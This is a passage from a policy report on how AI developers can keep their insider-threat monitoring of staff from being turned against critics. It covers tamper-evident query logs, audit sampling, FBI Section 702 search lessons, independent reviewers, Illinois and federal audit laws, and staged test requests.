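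A useful entry in a company's log gives a reason for the search that a reviewer can check in full, for example: "User 4417 copied 300 gigabytes of weights to an unlisted machine at 2:10 on Sunday. Transfer records for both machines, Friday to Sunday, should show which process started the copy." An entry of just "suspicious activity" gives the reviewer nothing specific to check, and it could be used to justify any search.

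The log has to record the search results and which of them the investigator opens, as well as the search terms, because he can find a critic's messages without typing her name. A search for everyone who mentioned the March release will return her messages along with 200 other people's. If he then opens only hers, the search terms will look harmless, but the list of opened items will show that he singled her out.

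### Making later changes visible

Someone who can edit the log can delete the record of an embarrassing search. *Insider Threat Overlays*, a 2018 guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists several controls for protecting audit records on government systems, including backups on separate machines, read-only access and cryptographic protection. But somebody has to administer those machines, and at a company that person may report to the head of security.

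A hash chain lets an outsider detect a change to the log, even if the administrator made it. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short number, its fingerprint. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on all earlier entries.

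Here is a toy version in which each log entry is a number below 97. The computer multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the new entry and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. It starts from 0, and the first three entries are 23, 58 and 40:

- Entry 1: 0 × 10 + 23 = 23, so the fingerprint is 23.
- Entry 2: 23 × 10 + 58 = 288, which leaves a fingerprint of 94.
- Entry 3: 94 × 10 + 40 = 980, which leaves a fingerprint of 10.

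An administrator now changes entry 2 from 58 to 12 to hide whose messages someone read. The second fingerprint should then be 48, the remainder when 23 × 10 + 12 = 242 is divided by 97. The third should be 35, the remainder when 48 × 10 + 40 = 520 is divided by 97. The log still shows 94 and 10, so anyone who repeats the arithmetic will notice the change.

But the administrator can overwrite the fingerprints too. Once he has replaced 94 with 48 and 10 with 35, the false log is consistent, and nobody can detect the change from the log alone, but an outsider who wrote down the original 10 can see that it no longer matches. The company therefore has to give the latest fingerprint to someone it does not control, such as the independent reviewer, and preferably to a second organisation as well.

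The company also has to send fingerprints of the search log to an outside computer often. If it sends one only at midnight, an investigator can run a search at ten in the morning and have the entry deleted before the fingerprint is sent. The safest arrangement is for the search tool to hold back results until the outside computer confirms that it has the new fingerprint. Searches would stop if that computer failed, so the company would need a spare.

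A real system needs a much stronger function than the toy one. A forger who has changed entry 2 to 12 could also change entry 3 from 40 to 15. The last fingerprint would then be the same as before, because 48 × 10 + 15 = 495, which leaves a remainder of 10. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 binary digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a false record that matches one.

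The fingerprints don't show the outsider whom the company is investigating, but he could guess an entry, hash his guess and check whether it matches. The system should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

A chain is awkward when someone needs to check a single entry. Suppose a dismissed employee sues, and her lawyer wants to know whether the company has produced the true record of a search. To connect that entry to the latest fingerprint, the lawyer would need every later entry in the log, and those name other people. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, avoids this. For a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the computer works in three steps:

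1. It hashes each entry separately.
2. It hashes the fingerprints of A and B together, and those of C and D together.
3. It hashes the two results together. The final number is the root, and the company lodges it outside.

To prove that C is genuine, the company gives the lawyer entry C with its random number, the fingerprint of D, and the joint fingerprint of A and B. She hashes C, combines the result with D's fingerprint, then combines that with the joint fingerprint of A and B and compares the answer with the lodged root. She learns nothing about the contents of the other three entries. Doubling the size of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of 2,000 entries needs at most 11. The company can also use the tree to prove that this month's log still contains everything in last month's.

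### Searches that leave no entry

Neither method proves that the log is complete. An administrator who opens a mailbox directly on the mail server creates no entry, and all the fingerprints will still match. A hash chain will also preserve whatever reason was entered, even if it is false.

The FBI's main search system did not record some searches or require a reason or approval for them. A filter listed people who were in contact with a foreign target, and staff could pick a name and read that person's communications. The Justice Department's National Security Division, whose lawyers audit the searches, learned of the filter in August 2024 and later concluded that picking a name was itself a search.

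The lawyers thought most of the searches would have met the legal standard, since the filter only narrowed a search that somebody had already had to justify. That is plausible, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that they could not check, because the data did not exist. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with logging.

The lawyers have no access to the system, but they occasionally find features like this one by watching FBI staff use the system. A company's reviewer should likewise sit beside the investigators several times a year and watch them work.

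Two further checks would catch some of what the reviewer misses, though neither will detect an investigator who photographs his screen. Mail and chat servers keep their own access records, so she can list each time someone opened a colleague's mailbox and look for the matching entry in the query log. She can also have someone run a harmless test search by every route, including filters, backups, administrators' tools and the AI search tool, and see which searches are missing from the log.

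### How many searches to review

Suppose program staff make 2,000 searches in a year and 12 of them are improper. If a reviewer picks 5 percent at random, or 100 searches, the chance that she picks none of the 12 is about 0.95^12, or 54 percent. She therefore has about a 46 percent chance of picking at least one. Reviewing 20 percent of the searches raises that chance to about 93 percent.

Those figures hold only if she recognises an improper search when she sees it. If she accepts a well-written false reason half the time, her chances fall to 26 percent and 72 percent.

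Auditing a random sample of searches can reveal that a monitoring program has a problem, but it does little to protect a particular critic. An executive needs only one search to learn who wrote to a regulator, and a 20 percent sample will miss that search four times out of five.

The simplest remedy is to review every search. At 20 minutes each, 2,000 searches take 667 hours, or about 17 working weeks for one reviewer, which a company that can afford to train a leading AI model can easily afford. The National Security Division reviewed all 9,089 searches that the FBI labelled as being about an American in the year to April 2025.

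A company that will not pay for this should at least review every search that involved a person who has raised concerns, along with a random sample of the rest. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 searches involved such people, and nine of the 12 improper searches are among those 40. Reviewing all 40 would take about 13 hours and would include all nine. The random sample is still necessary because some critics will have confided only in a friend, so nobody will have put them on a list.

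Searches of internal critics' data get extra scrutiny. The reviewer has to hold the list of those critics, and the security team must never see it. She would compile it from internal complaints, grievances and open letters, and add anyone who asks. It would name everyone who has complained, even in confidence, which would make it very valuable to an executive hunting for a leaker. An investigator who saw it could also avoid the extra scrutiny by searching the mailbox of a critic's closest colleague, which would contain many of the same conversations.

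Letting investigators flag their own sensitive searches is a poor substitute. FBI staff must say whether a search concerns a politician, a journalist or a religious group, among others, and some of these searches need the deputy director's approval. One user identified seven searches as media-related on the approval form but did not mark them as sensitive in the system and never obtained the deputy director's approval. Another employee wrongly treated several media searches as not sensitive, and the FBI referred that employee for investigation. That employee may have made an honest mistake, but an investigator with something to hide would have reason to mislabel searches deliberately.

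The reviewer can also reveal the list of critics through her questions. If she asks investigators only about searches that involved people on it, they will soon work out who those people are. For each of these searches, she should also ask about several others chosen at random.

She should also compare rates. If the people on her list make up 4 percent of the staff but 15 percent of those whose messages the program opened, the board ought to ask why, even if each search had a plausible reason.

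### Whether being watched changes what people do

Hospitals have a similar problem with staff who look up patients they are not treating. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested email warnings at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees for opening a patient's record without permission. The researchers randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email the night they were flagged. It said that the system had identified the access and that the access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

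Four (2 percent) of the employees who received the email did it again, compared with 90 (40 percent) of those who did not receive it. The medical centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warning alone seems to account for the difference.

The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomised, although the text describes random selection. The methods section describes the statistical test as a way to compare hospitals' Medicaid costs, which looks like a leftover from another paper. One of the three researchers worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting this kind of access. The gap between 2 and 40 percent is too wide for the choice of test to matter, but it comes from a single hospital.

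Nearly all the repeat violations involved the same patient as the employee's first violation, so most of these employees were probably curious about somebody they knew. An investigator who searches a critic's messages on an executive's instructions is under more pressure, and a warning email may not stop him. The trial also measured only repeat violations, so it cannot show whether warnings deter first violations.

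Even so, a reviewer who opened the log once a quarter would usually be too late to prevent a repeat violation. Of the 326 repeat violations among employees who heard nothing, 88 came within ten days of the first, and only 56 came after more than 90 days. It would be better for the log to automatically alert the investigator and the reviewer as soon as a search lacks a matching approval or goes outside the approved dates.

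### The FBI's searches before and after

The FBI's experience is closer to a company's, because its investigators were trained staff doing their jobs. In 2020 and 2021, the Justice Department found that they had searched, without enough facts to justify it, for people arrested during the previous summer's protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Official estimates of searches for Americans have since fallen steeply.

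| Year to November | Searches for Americans | Main changes in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Menu of reasons in use since 2019 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Lawyers approve large batches; searches leave out Section 702 data unless staff opt in; free-text reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Deputy director approves the most sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Reason comes before the search; penalties for repeated negligence |
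| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers approve every search for an American; Justice Department audits them all |
| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI rebuilds the unlogged filter |

The figures up to 2024 come from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's report, and the last figure comes from a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The count fell by 99.8 percent between 2021 and 2024, but not all of that drop should be credited to written reasons and audits.

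The 2021 figure was unusually high to begin with. A law firm's summary, *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022), explains that the FBI ran large batches of search terms that year while investigating foreign hackers who were trying to get into critical infrastructure. The batches included about 1.9 million terms relating to potential victims, and the FBI counted each term as a separate search.

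The FBI also changed how it counts searches. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* reports that the FBI first gave totals of up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and around 200,000 for 2022, then switched to a number closer to how many Americans it had searched for. Comparing the old 200,000 with the new 57,094 gives a fall of 71 percent, but the fall is 52 percent when repeated searches are removed from both years.

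A change of default explains another large part of the drop. Until mid-2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, and many staff searched it by accident. The surveillance court thought the switch to opting in was the only apparent explanation for the sharp drop that followed. The change protected people whose messages would otherwise have been searched, and a company can copy it by leaving message archives out of every search unless an investigator asks for them. But this protection came from the software's design and would have happened without any audit.

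The share of searches that broke the rules is a better measure of whether requiring reasons and approvals works. Among the searches that the National Security Division checked, the share that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to less than 1 percent in the year to April 2025. In that year, 127 of the 9,089 searches broke some rule. Of these, 37 contained typing errors, 49 lacked a lawyer's approval, and 18 failed because there were too few facts to justify them.

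The evidence is strongest for having a lawyer approve batches of searches. The division found tens of thousands of improper searches from batches between 2019 and 2021. Since September 2023, when approval became compulsory for every batch, it has checked them all and found two searches that failed the standard. Part of this drop is because staff now request and run far fewer batches than before.

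The improvement is probably real, but the percentages make it look more certain than it is. The lawyers checked only samples before 2024 and every labelled search afterwards, so the rates are not strictly comparable. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the lawyers' judgements and did not examine individual searches. It also did not try to separate each reform's effect, and it declined to conclude after one year that the problems were over.

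The count also leaves out every search made through the unlogged filter, so the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. Just Security, which published the critics' case, makes this point and argues that the share of searches that followed the rules is also unknown. The problem may extend beyond the FBI, since Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* says the CIA and the National Security Agency used similar filters without logging the searches.

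In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly ordered the filters rebuilt. Its ruling was due for release by September 13 but was still secret on October 27, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses also worried that auditing had made staff reluctant to run searches they should run, and that they might miss a threat as a result. The witnesses blamed the paperwork, repeated questions from two sets of auditors, and fear of what some staff called "FISA jail". The fear seems exaggerated, since the FBI found negligence in only six of the more than 800 cases it examined under its new penalties, and none of the staff who ran searches admitted to being reluctant themselves. But a head of security at an AI developer could fairly raise the same objection to auditing.

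Since June 2023, one FBI field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches about foreigners. Its lawyers did not find this a heavy burden, and its agents liked having proof of approval. A company can further reduce its monitoring staff's fear of audits by stating in its rules that a typing error is not misconduct, and by having one reviewer ask the questions.

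### A log kept for show

Some companies will keep a query log mainly so that they can say they have one. The easiest sign to spot is the same reason copied from search to search. Searches within a single case naturally involve the same facts, so the reviewer should compare reasons across cases. If 300 searches in 40 unrelated cases all give the reason "insider risk review", nobody is thinking about the reason before searching or reading it afterwards.

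A log with no rejected requests is suspicious. Investigators may have learned to ask only for what they need, but then the log should contain some requests that the approvers narrowed. The FBI recorded only the sensitive searches that its deputy director approved, so it had no data when the inspector general's staff asked how many he had rejected. One witness thought it was two or three.

Other reports of zero deserve the same suspicion. When the surveillance court read a report that the FBI had made no searches in three months purely for evidence of a crime, it replied that this "strains credulity". If a company reports that its investigators never mistype a name, exceed an approved date range or open the wrong file, it probably isn't checking for those errors.

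Finally, the reviewer may have no time to read the log. The FBI's audit unit for these searches had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. In 2025 the FBI eliminated the post of the assistant director who led the unit's parent office and moved that office into another division. An outsider can test a company's claim by comparing the reviewer's hours with the number of searches. A reviewer who works on the log for one eight-hour day a month can read about 290 searches a year at 20 minutes each. If the company reports that she reviewed all 2,000, she spent an average of less than three minutes on each.

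## Giving a board committee or outside body the power to review

The earlier safeguards all rely on an independent reviewer, a person or body outside the management chain with the right to inspect the program and its query log. The reviewer reads the log, holds the outside share of the key to employees' names, and keeps the confidential list of critics. Letting the chief executive dismiss the reviewer seriously weakens these safeguards, because the reviewer then has good reason not to look too closely at the chief executive's searches.

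A company can give this job to a board committee, an internal ombudsperson (an official who hears staff complaints), an outside auditor or law firm, a body that represents employees, or a regulator.

### Comparing the possible reviewers

The power to remove a reviewer matters more than the power to appoint one. An executive may misjudge the reviewer he appoints, but if he can also remove her, he can do so the first time she refuses to approve a search.

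The reviewer also needs the power to inspect without notice. The log's fingerprints would expose tampering, but investigators can keep records elsewhere, such as a spreadsheet of suspected leakers, and a week's warning would give them time to move those records. She also needs the power to stop a search, because a critical report six months later would not help an employee whose letter to a regulator the executive has already read.

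| Reviewer | Who appoints and removes it | Inspection without notice | Power to stop a search | If the suspect is the chief executive or a director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | The full board | Wide in principle, but staff fetch the records | Yes, if it hears in time | Can act against the chief executive, less easily against a fellow director |
| Internal ombudsperson | Usually management | Easy, since she works in the building | Only if the rules grant it | Stuck, unless she may go outside the company |
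| Outside auditor or law firm | The company, which can hire another next year | Only what the contract allows | Rarely | Reports to its client, the company |
| Employee body | The staff | Only what the company has agreed to | Strong, if it holds part of the key | Independent, but cannot discipline anyone |
| Regulator | The government | Only with a legal power to inspect | Usually through a court | Can act against either |

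Unlike any other reviewer inside the company, a board committee belongs to the body that can dismiss the chief executive, but its members have little time for reviews. Three directors who each spend four eight-hour days a year on the program have 96 hours between them, and reading 2,000 searches takes about 667 hours. Directors also receive complaints. Leopold Aschenbrenner sent his 2023 memo on OpenAI's security to some board members, so a search of his messages would have turned up messages to the people supervising the search.

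An ombudsperson is easier for staff to reach. An engineer who suspects that someone has read her messages can ask the ombudsperson in person to check. But the ombudsperson's salary, budget and promotion usually depend on management, which can also abolish the post in a reorganisation without criticising the ombudsperson's work.

An outside firm can supply people who know how to read access logs, and its reputation suffers if it misses an abuse. But it also wants the company to hire it again. A law firm also owes a duty to the company as its client, and may be defending the company against employees whom the program has searched.

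A company cannot dismiss a regulator, and a regulator, unlike an employee body, can take action against a director. But a government may have its own reasons for wanting to know who thinks what at an AI company. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks officials hostile to the company would probably use any discretion they had to extract political concessions from it. A regulator with unrestricted access to staff messages could also learn which employees to put pressure on. The regulator should normally see the query log with pseudonyms in place of names, and ask for a name only when investigating a particular search.

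Each reviewer has a different weakness, so a company does better to divide the job. An outside reviewer with a small staff can do the daily work. The board committee appoints her for a fixed term, say five years, and needs the agreement of elected employee representatives both to appoint her and to remove her early. She reports to the committee but sends any report about a director to a regulator named in her contract. An executive can then misuse the program unnoticed only if several people fail at once.

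### The oversight that AI developers already have

OpenAI has a board committee that could do part of this work. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its published rules for managing severe risks, has three sentences on insider threats. OpenAI screens and trains its employees and contractors, uses "internal monitoring for anomalous activity" to identify potential risks early, and runs its models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing data by default. The framework does not assign anyone outside the security team to review that monitoring.

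The framework mentions OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, only when it describes how the framework itself can be changed. The chief information security officer, the general counsel and other senior staff may propose changes, and the legal department manages the process. The company then presents material changes to the committee "for oversight" and publishes them within 30 days. The framework does not say that the committee can inspect or stop a search. The committee may have wider powers under its own charter, but the framework does not tell employees who checks the monitoring.

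OpenAI also lists outside checks on its security, including penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. A company needs these tests, but they measure how well its defences keep people out. A monitoring program could do well in all of them even if its investigators regularly read critics' messages.

In late September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company promises to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent board committee to receive the resulting reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

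On paper, this arrangement is close to what staff monitoring needs. An outside auditor reports to independent directors, and the managers who run the controls cannot be the only source of information about them. But the controls apply to AI models. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, they cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems. The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Even if a company applied that standard to staff monitoring, it would be the wrong one, because a tool that an executive bought to find leakers could meet it.

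The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. A board could still use the accord as a starting point. Once the board has an independent committee and an outside auditor under contract, it can add reviewing the query log to their duties with a single resolution.

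### Evaluators who work inside the company

In the autumn of 2026, two developers gave outsiders deeper access than an ordinary auditor would have. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware, internal tools and systems. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except for some categories that it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures (the internal designs of models). OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

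Evaluators who work in the building could notice how a company treats its critics. They hear employees complain at lunch and see whether someone who raised an objection still has access to her project the next week. But both arrangements, as reported, concern the safety of AI systems. An evaluator who heard about an improper search would have no clear right to see the log entry, and the company might redact the evaluator's account of it.

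These evaluators are also insiders, because they have authorised access to the company's systems. Unless their agreements exclude it, the insider-threat program can monitor them like everyone else. An employee who uses the company's chat system to tell an evaluator about misuse of the program would also be telling the people who run it. A reviewer of staff monitoring should have her own phone number, email server and meeting place, and the purpose statement should protect contact with her in the same way as contact with a regulator.

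OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers whose phones its security team examined shows why such review matters. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he lost his job for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI alleges a "pattern of misconduct" but has not published the details. Jasmine Wang, another of the three, worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

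Her worry applies whoever is right about the dismissals. If employees believe they can lose their jobs for talking to an outside evaluator, they will tell her only what they would tell their manager. A company that invites evaluators in can address this by giving staff a written list of topics they may discuss without asking first, and the list should include the monitoring program.

### What the Illinois audits will cover

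Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. From January 1, 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires them to hire a third party to audit them every year. The act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result.

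The audit covers only Section 10 of the law, which requires the company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against transfer by "internal or external parties", so the auditor will have to look at some defences against insiders. But neither the framework nor the audit has to address how the company limits the monitoring of its staff. The ban on retaliating against whistleblowers is in Section 20, which the audit does not cover.

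A company could close this gap voluntarily by writing its limits on staff monitoring into its framework, for example under the internal governance practices that the Act also requires. Under the Act, the company must comply with its own framework, and an outside auditor checks every year whether it has, so the audit would then cover this promise to employees. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation of the framework and up to $3 million for each later one.

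This is the best legal basis in the Illinois text, though it is weak. A million dollars is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company the Act covers. The company can also remove the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. And its lawyers could argue that a framework about catastrophic risk has nothing to do with who reads employees' messages. But staff are often the first to notice such a risk, and the company will not hear from them if they expect punishment.

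The auditor formally has fairly broad access, including to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The company may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. It then publishes her report, redacted for trade secrets and security, and sends the same version to the state. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The Act also does not prevent a company from hiring a more agreeable auditor the following year.

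Illinois requires large developers to let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously inside the company. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers this stronger than California's approach because the company must send the employee monthly updates and summarise the reports for its officers and directors every quarter. The law deals directly with accused executives only by allowing the company to withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it.

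The Illinois text keeps the report from the accused but allows it to go to his deputy, who could then show it to him. A reviewer of staff monitoring should also withhold the report from the accused's subordinates. She should treat an accusation against a junior investigator as a possible accusation against whoever gave the order.

### Federal bills that could replace the state audits

Congress could override the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would bar states from legislating on how companies build AI, though they could still regulate how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If such a freeze began in January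 2027, it would probably block the Illinois audits due in 2028 and 2029.

In return, the draft offered federal audits that were stronger in some ways. Large developers would hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to company records, personnel and systems. An auditor could ask to see the query log and interview the people in it. But her task would be to check the company's safety plan, so she would have to persuade the company that the log was relevant. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

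A bill that Anthropic drafted and showed privately to members of Congress would also override state rules on third-party audits. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers instead, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which draws on Politico's report. As in Illinois, the company could pay the evaluators directly if the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department, but those kinds do not include a chief executive reading his critics' messages.

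The draft met heavy criticism in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan are sponsoring in the House. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic then said it would revise the text. Wiblin, another critic, thought the company was offering to let states set standards for evaluators. If states gain that power, one might require evaluators to examine how a developer uses its monitoring data.

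The Illinois audit requirement remains law for now. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. A federal task force that Trump created on October 4 has until early February 2027 to recommend how the government should oversee AI, according to MeriTalk. Illinois also lets developers follow federal rules instead, if the state has approved those rules as equivalent and they require audits at least substantially as strict as its own.

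A company that wants its staff monitoring reviewed will therefore have to arrange it itself, whichever of these texts prevails.

### An employee veto

The monitoring is most likely to harm employees, so there is a good case for giving them more than a right to complain afterwards. In the encrypted logging scheme by Aßmuth and colleagues, the works council holds part of the key, which amounts to a veto. The record stays closed unless the council acts, so it can block access without persuading management or going to court.

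Security staff object strongly to giving employee representatives this power. The representatives could tip off a colleague or might refuse every request on principle, and a foreign intelligence service would soon learn that they are worth recruiting. The risk of a tip-off is smaller if they see only a page that identifies the colleague as "user 4417" and never see the evidence behind it. If they refuse a request, the rules can require an arbitrator to decide within a day, while the automatic limits on copying weights remain in force.

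Representatives could also be too compliant. They work for the company, and some will want to become managers there. They may dislike a particular critic as much as management does, especially if her complaint delayed a product that affects the value of everyone's shares. Staff should be able to replace representatives by vote, and representatives should not be the only ones with a veto.

Giving representatives a say over the system is more useful than giving them a say over each case. If the company needs their consent to add a data source, switch on a supplier's new indicator or widen the register of assets, they can stop the slow expansion that makes misuse easy. These decisions come up a few times a year and rarely during an emergency. A veto over individual searches would give representatives more work and more secrets to keep, and the outside reviewer can handle those searches.

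### How leaders could get around the reviewer

An executive who cannot dismiss reviewers may still be able to weaken oversight by leaving vacant posts unfilled. Suppose a review body has five members and needs three to make a decision. If three leave and nobody appoints successors, the remaining two can still read the log but cannot refuse a search, even though the company has not formally abolished the body.

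The rules should state in advance what happens when seats on the review body are vacant. If searches may go ahead whenever the body cannot meet, an executive gains by emptying it. Requiring the body's share of the key to recover any name gives him a strong reason to fill the seats instead. The company should appoint alternates ahead of time so that it can still respond to a real theft, and members should stay in office until their successors arrive. A reviewer who leaves early should be free to explain why in writing to her successor, the staff representatives and the regulator.

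A chief executive who wants to know who talked to a reporter can also hire a private firm and have the IT department send it a copy of the suspect's mailbox. The search won't appear in the insider-threat program's log because the program didn't run it. The rules should therefore apply to the data, whoever searches it. Any export of staff messages should require the same key and create the same log entry, whether it goes to the security team or to a contractor.

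An outside firm can also learn a lot without company data, by following people or talking to their friends. The reviewer can't block that with a key, but the firm will bill the company, so she should have access to the payments ledger and check it a few times a year for payments to investigators, forensic specialists and unfamiliar law firms. The company's policy should require her approval before anyone hires such a firm to investigate an employee.

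An executive can try to keep an inquiry into a critic from a reviewer by claiming legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer secret, normally so that the client can get honest legal advice. The executive asks the general counsel to direct the inquiry, then tells the reviewer that all of it is privileged.

A company that shows legal advice to an outsider may lose the right to withhold it in court. The reviewer can work without seeing that advice, because she needs to know who searched which records, when, and on what grounds. The search tool records these facts automatically in a query log before a lawyer writes anything. The company should promise in the reviewer's contract never to claim legal privilege over this log, and investigators should write their grounds without including legal advice. If the general counsel says a search cannot be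 described without revealing advice, an outside lawyer chosen by the reviewer can read the entry and decide.

The same search can be labelled a leak investigation, a personnel matter, preparation for a lawsuit or routine maintenance. At an AI developer it can also be labelled research, since engineers have good reasons to read the logs of internal AI tools. The reviewer's authority should therefore depend on what someone does. If a person opens records that the insider-threat program can search and that concern an identifiable employee, the reviewer should be able to inspect that access, whatever the person's department or the project's name.

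An inquiry that is accurately labelled at the start may also move beyond its stated purpose. OpenAI's investigation of the three researchers reportedly began after a September article about the design of its Astra model. Tracing the leak of a secret model design is a proper use of a monitoring program. Looking into which safety organisations the researchers spoke to, and how often, would be a different inquiry. An independent reviewer with access to the case file could determine whether the investigators kept to the leak, and could publish the answer without revealing anything about the design.

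### A staged request for a critic's messages

The reviewer can test whether the company's rules work by having someone with real authority ask the security team for something improper and watching what the team does. The chief executive should not know the date of the test, because part of the purpose is to see how people respond to a request that seems to come from the top.

The staged case needs a critic, but nobody should read a real critic's messages for a test. The reviewer can ask an employee who has openly criticised the company to volunteer, and replace his mailbox with invented messages for the week. One is a note to a regulator containing a phrase that appears nowhere else. A director who has agreed to help then writes to the head of security: "I'm hearing worrying things about how Daniel handles data. Can you go through his last six months and let me know if he's been in touch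 with any journalists? Please keep this between us."

The message names no registered asset or specific act. The request covers far too long a period, includes a search for contact with the press and is meant to be kept secret. It also sounds like something a worried director might really send.

In a clear pass, the head of security asks the director which asset is at risk and what Daniel is supposed to have done. When she gets no answer, she refuses in writing and enters the refusal in the query log that day. Nobody opens the mailbox, and the reviewer learns of the request from the log before hearing about it from the director.

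The test can fail in less obvious ways than a full search:

- The head of security refuses by phone and records nothing, so a real director could try again with someone more junior.
- An analyst offers to help with the wording: "If you can say he moved some files, we can open it."
- Somebody takes a quick look and tells the director that there is nothing to worry about.
- The security team refuses, but a colleague in the legal department exports the mailbox.
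- The director asks the AI search tool himself, and it returns the planted phrase.

The phrase helps with the last three. If it turns up in a summary, a chat or an executive's notes, someone has read the mailbox, even if the log contains no entry.

A team could pass every test that stages an improper request by refusing all requests, but it would then be useless against a thief. The reviewer should therefore also stage legitimate requests that the team should approve. She might have an engineer copy a large dummy file labelled as model weights to an unlisted machine at night, then check whether investigators get the engineer's name and the right three days of transfer records within a few hours.

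One test a year gives a reviewer little evidence of whether the security team would refuse improper requests. A team that gives in 30 percent of the time has about a 24 percent chance of passing four independent tests (0.7^4), but only about a 1.4 percent chance of passing 12. The requests should also vary, since a team that has learned to refuse a director's email may still help a friendly manager who asks in the corridor.

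Some managers will object that staged requests are deceptive and make colleagues suspicious of one another. The company can reduce the harm by telling everyone that the tests take place and by not punishing an analyst who fails one, since the pressure came from someone who could end her career. Some of the suspicion is also intended, because it lets an analyst who receives a real request from a director reply that she assumes it is a test and has logged it as one, which is much easier than accusing him of wrongdoing.

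If a test fails, the reviewer withholds her share of the key, except for emergency requests, until the company has fixed the weakness and passed a new test. In the new test, the staged director should ask for the same mailbox by the route that worked the first time.

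## Handling a security case against someone who has raised concerns

People who criticise their employer sometimes also break its rules, and the company must be able to discipline them when they do. It must also be able to show that it would have treated anyone else the same way. That is difficult if the security team knew who had complained before it opened the case, so the company should withhold complaints from the team from the start.

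### Keeping reporting channels out of the logs

An anonymous channel can still expose an employee through the device she uses to reach it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises staff who report anonymously through its Integrity Line that the company cannot access metadata that would identify them. The promise is plausible because the line sits on an outside provider's domain, but it covers only the provider's records. An employee who opens the page on a company laptop may leave several traces before she types anything. The laptop looks up the site's address through a company server, the company's web filter records the connection, and monitoring software may capture the screen.

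One link in the policy also appears to be an internal shortcut, which works only on the company's network, and the server behind such a shortcut can record who clicked. Whether a report stays anonymous therefore depends on the company's settings as well as on the provider, though none of this shows that OpenAI looks at these records.

A few rules would close most of these gaps:

- An outside provider hosts the channel, employees reach it without their company login, and the contract forbids the provider to pass on network addresses, times or device details.
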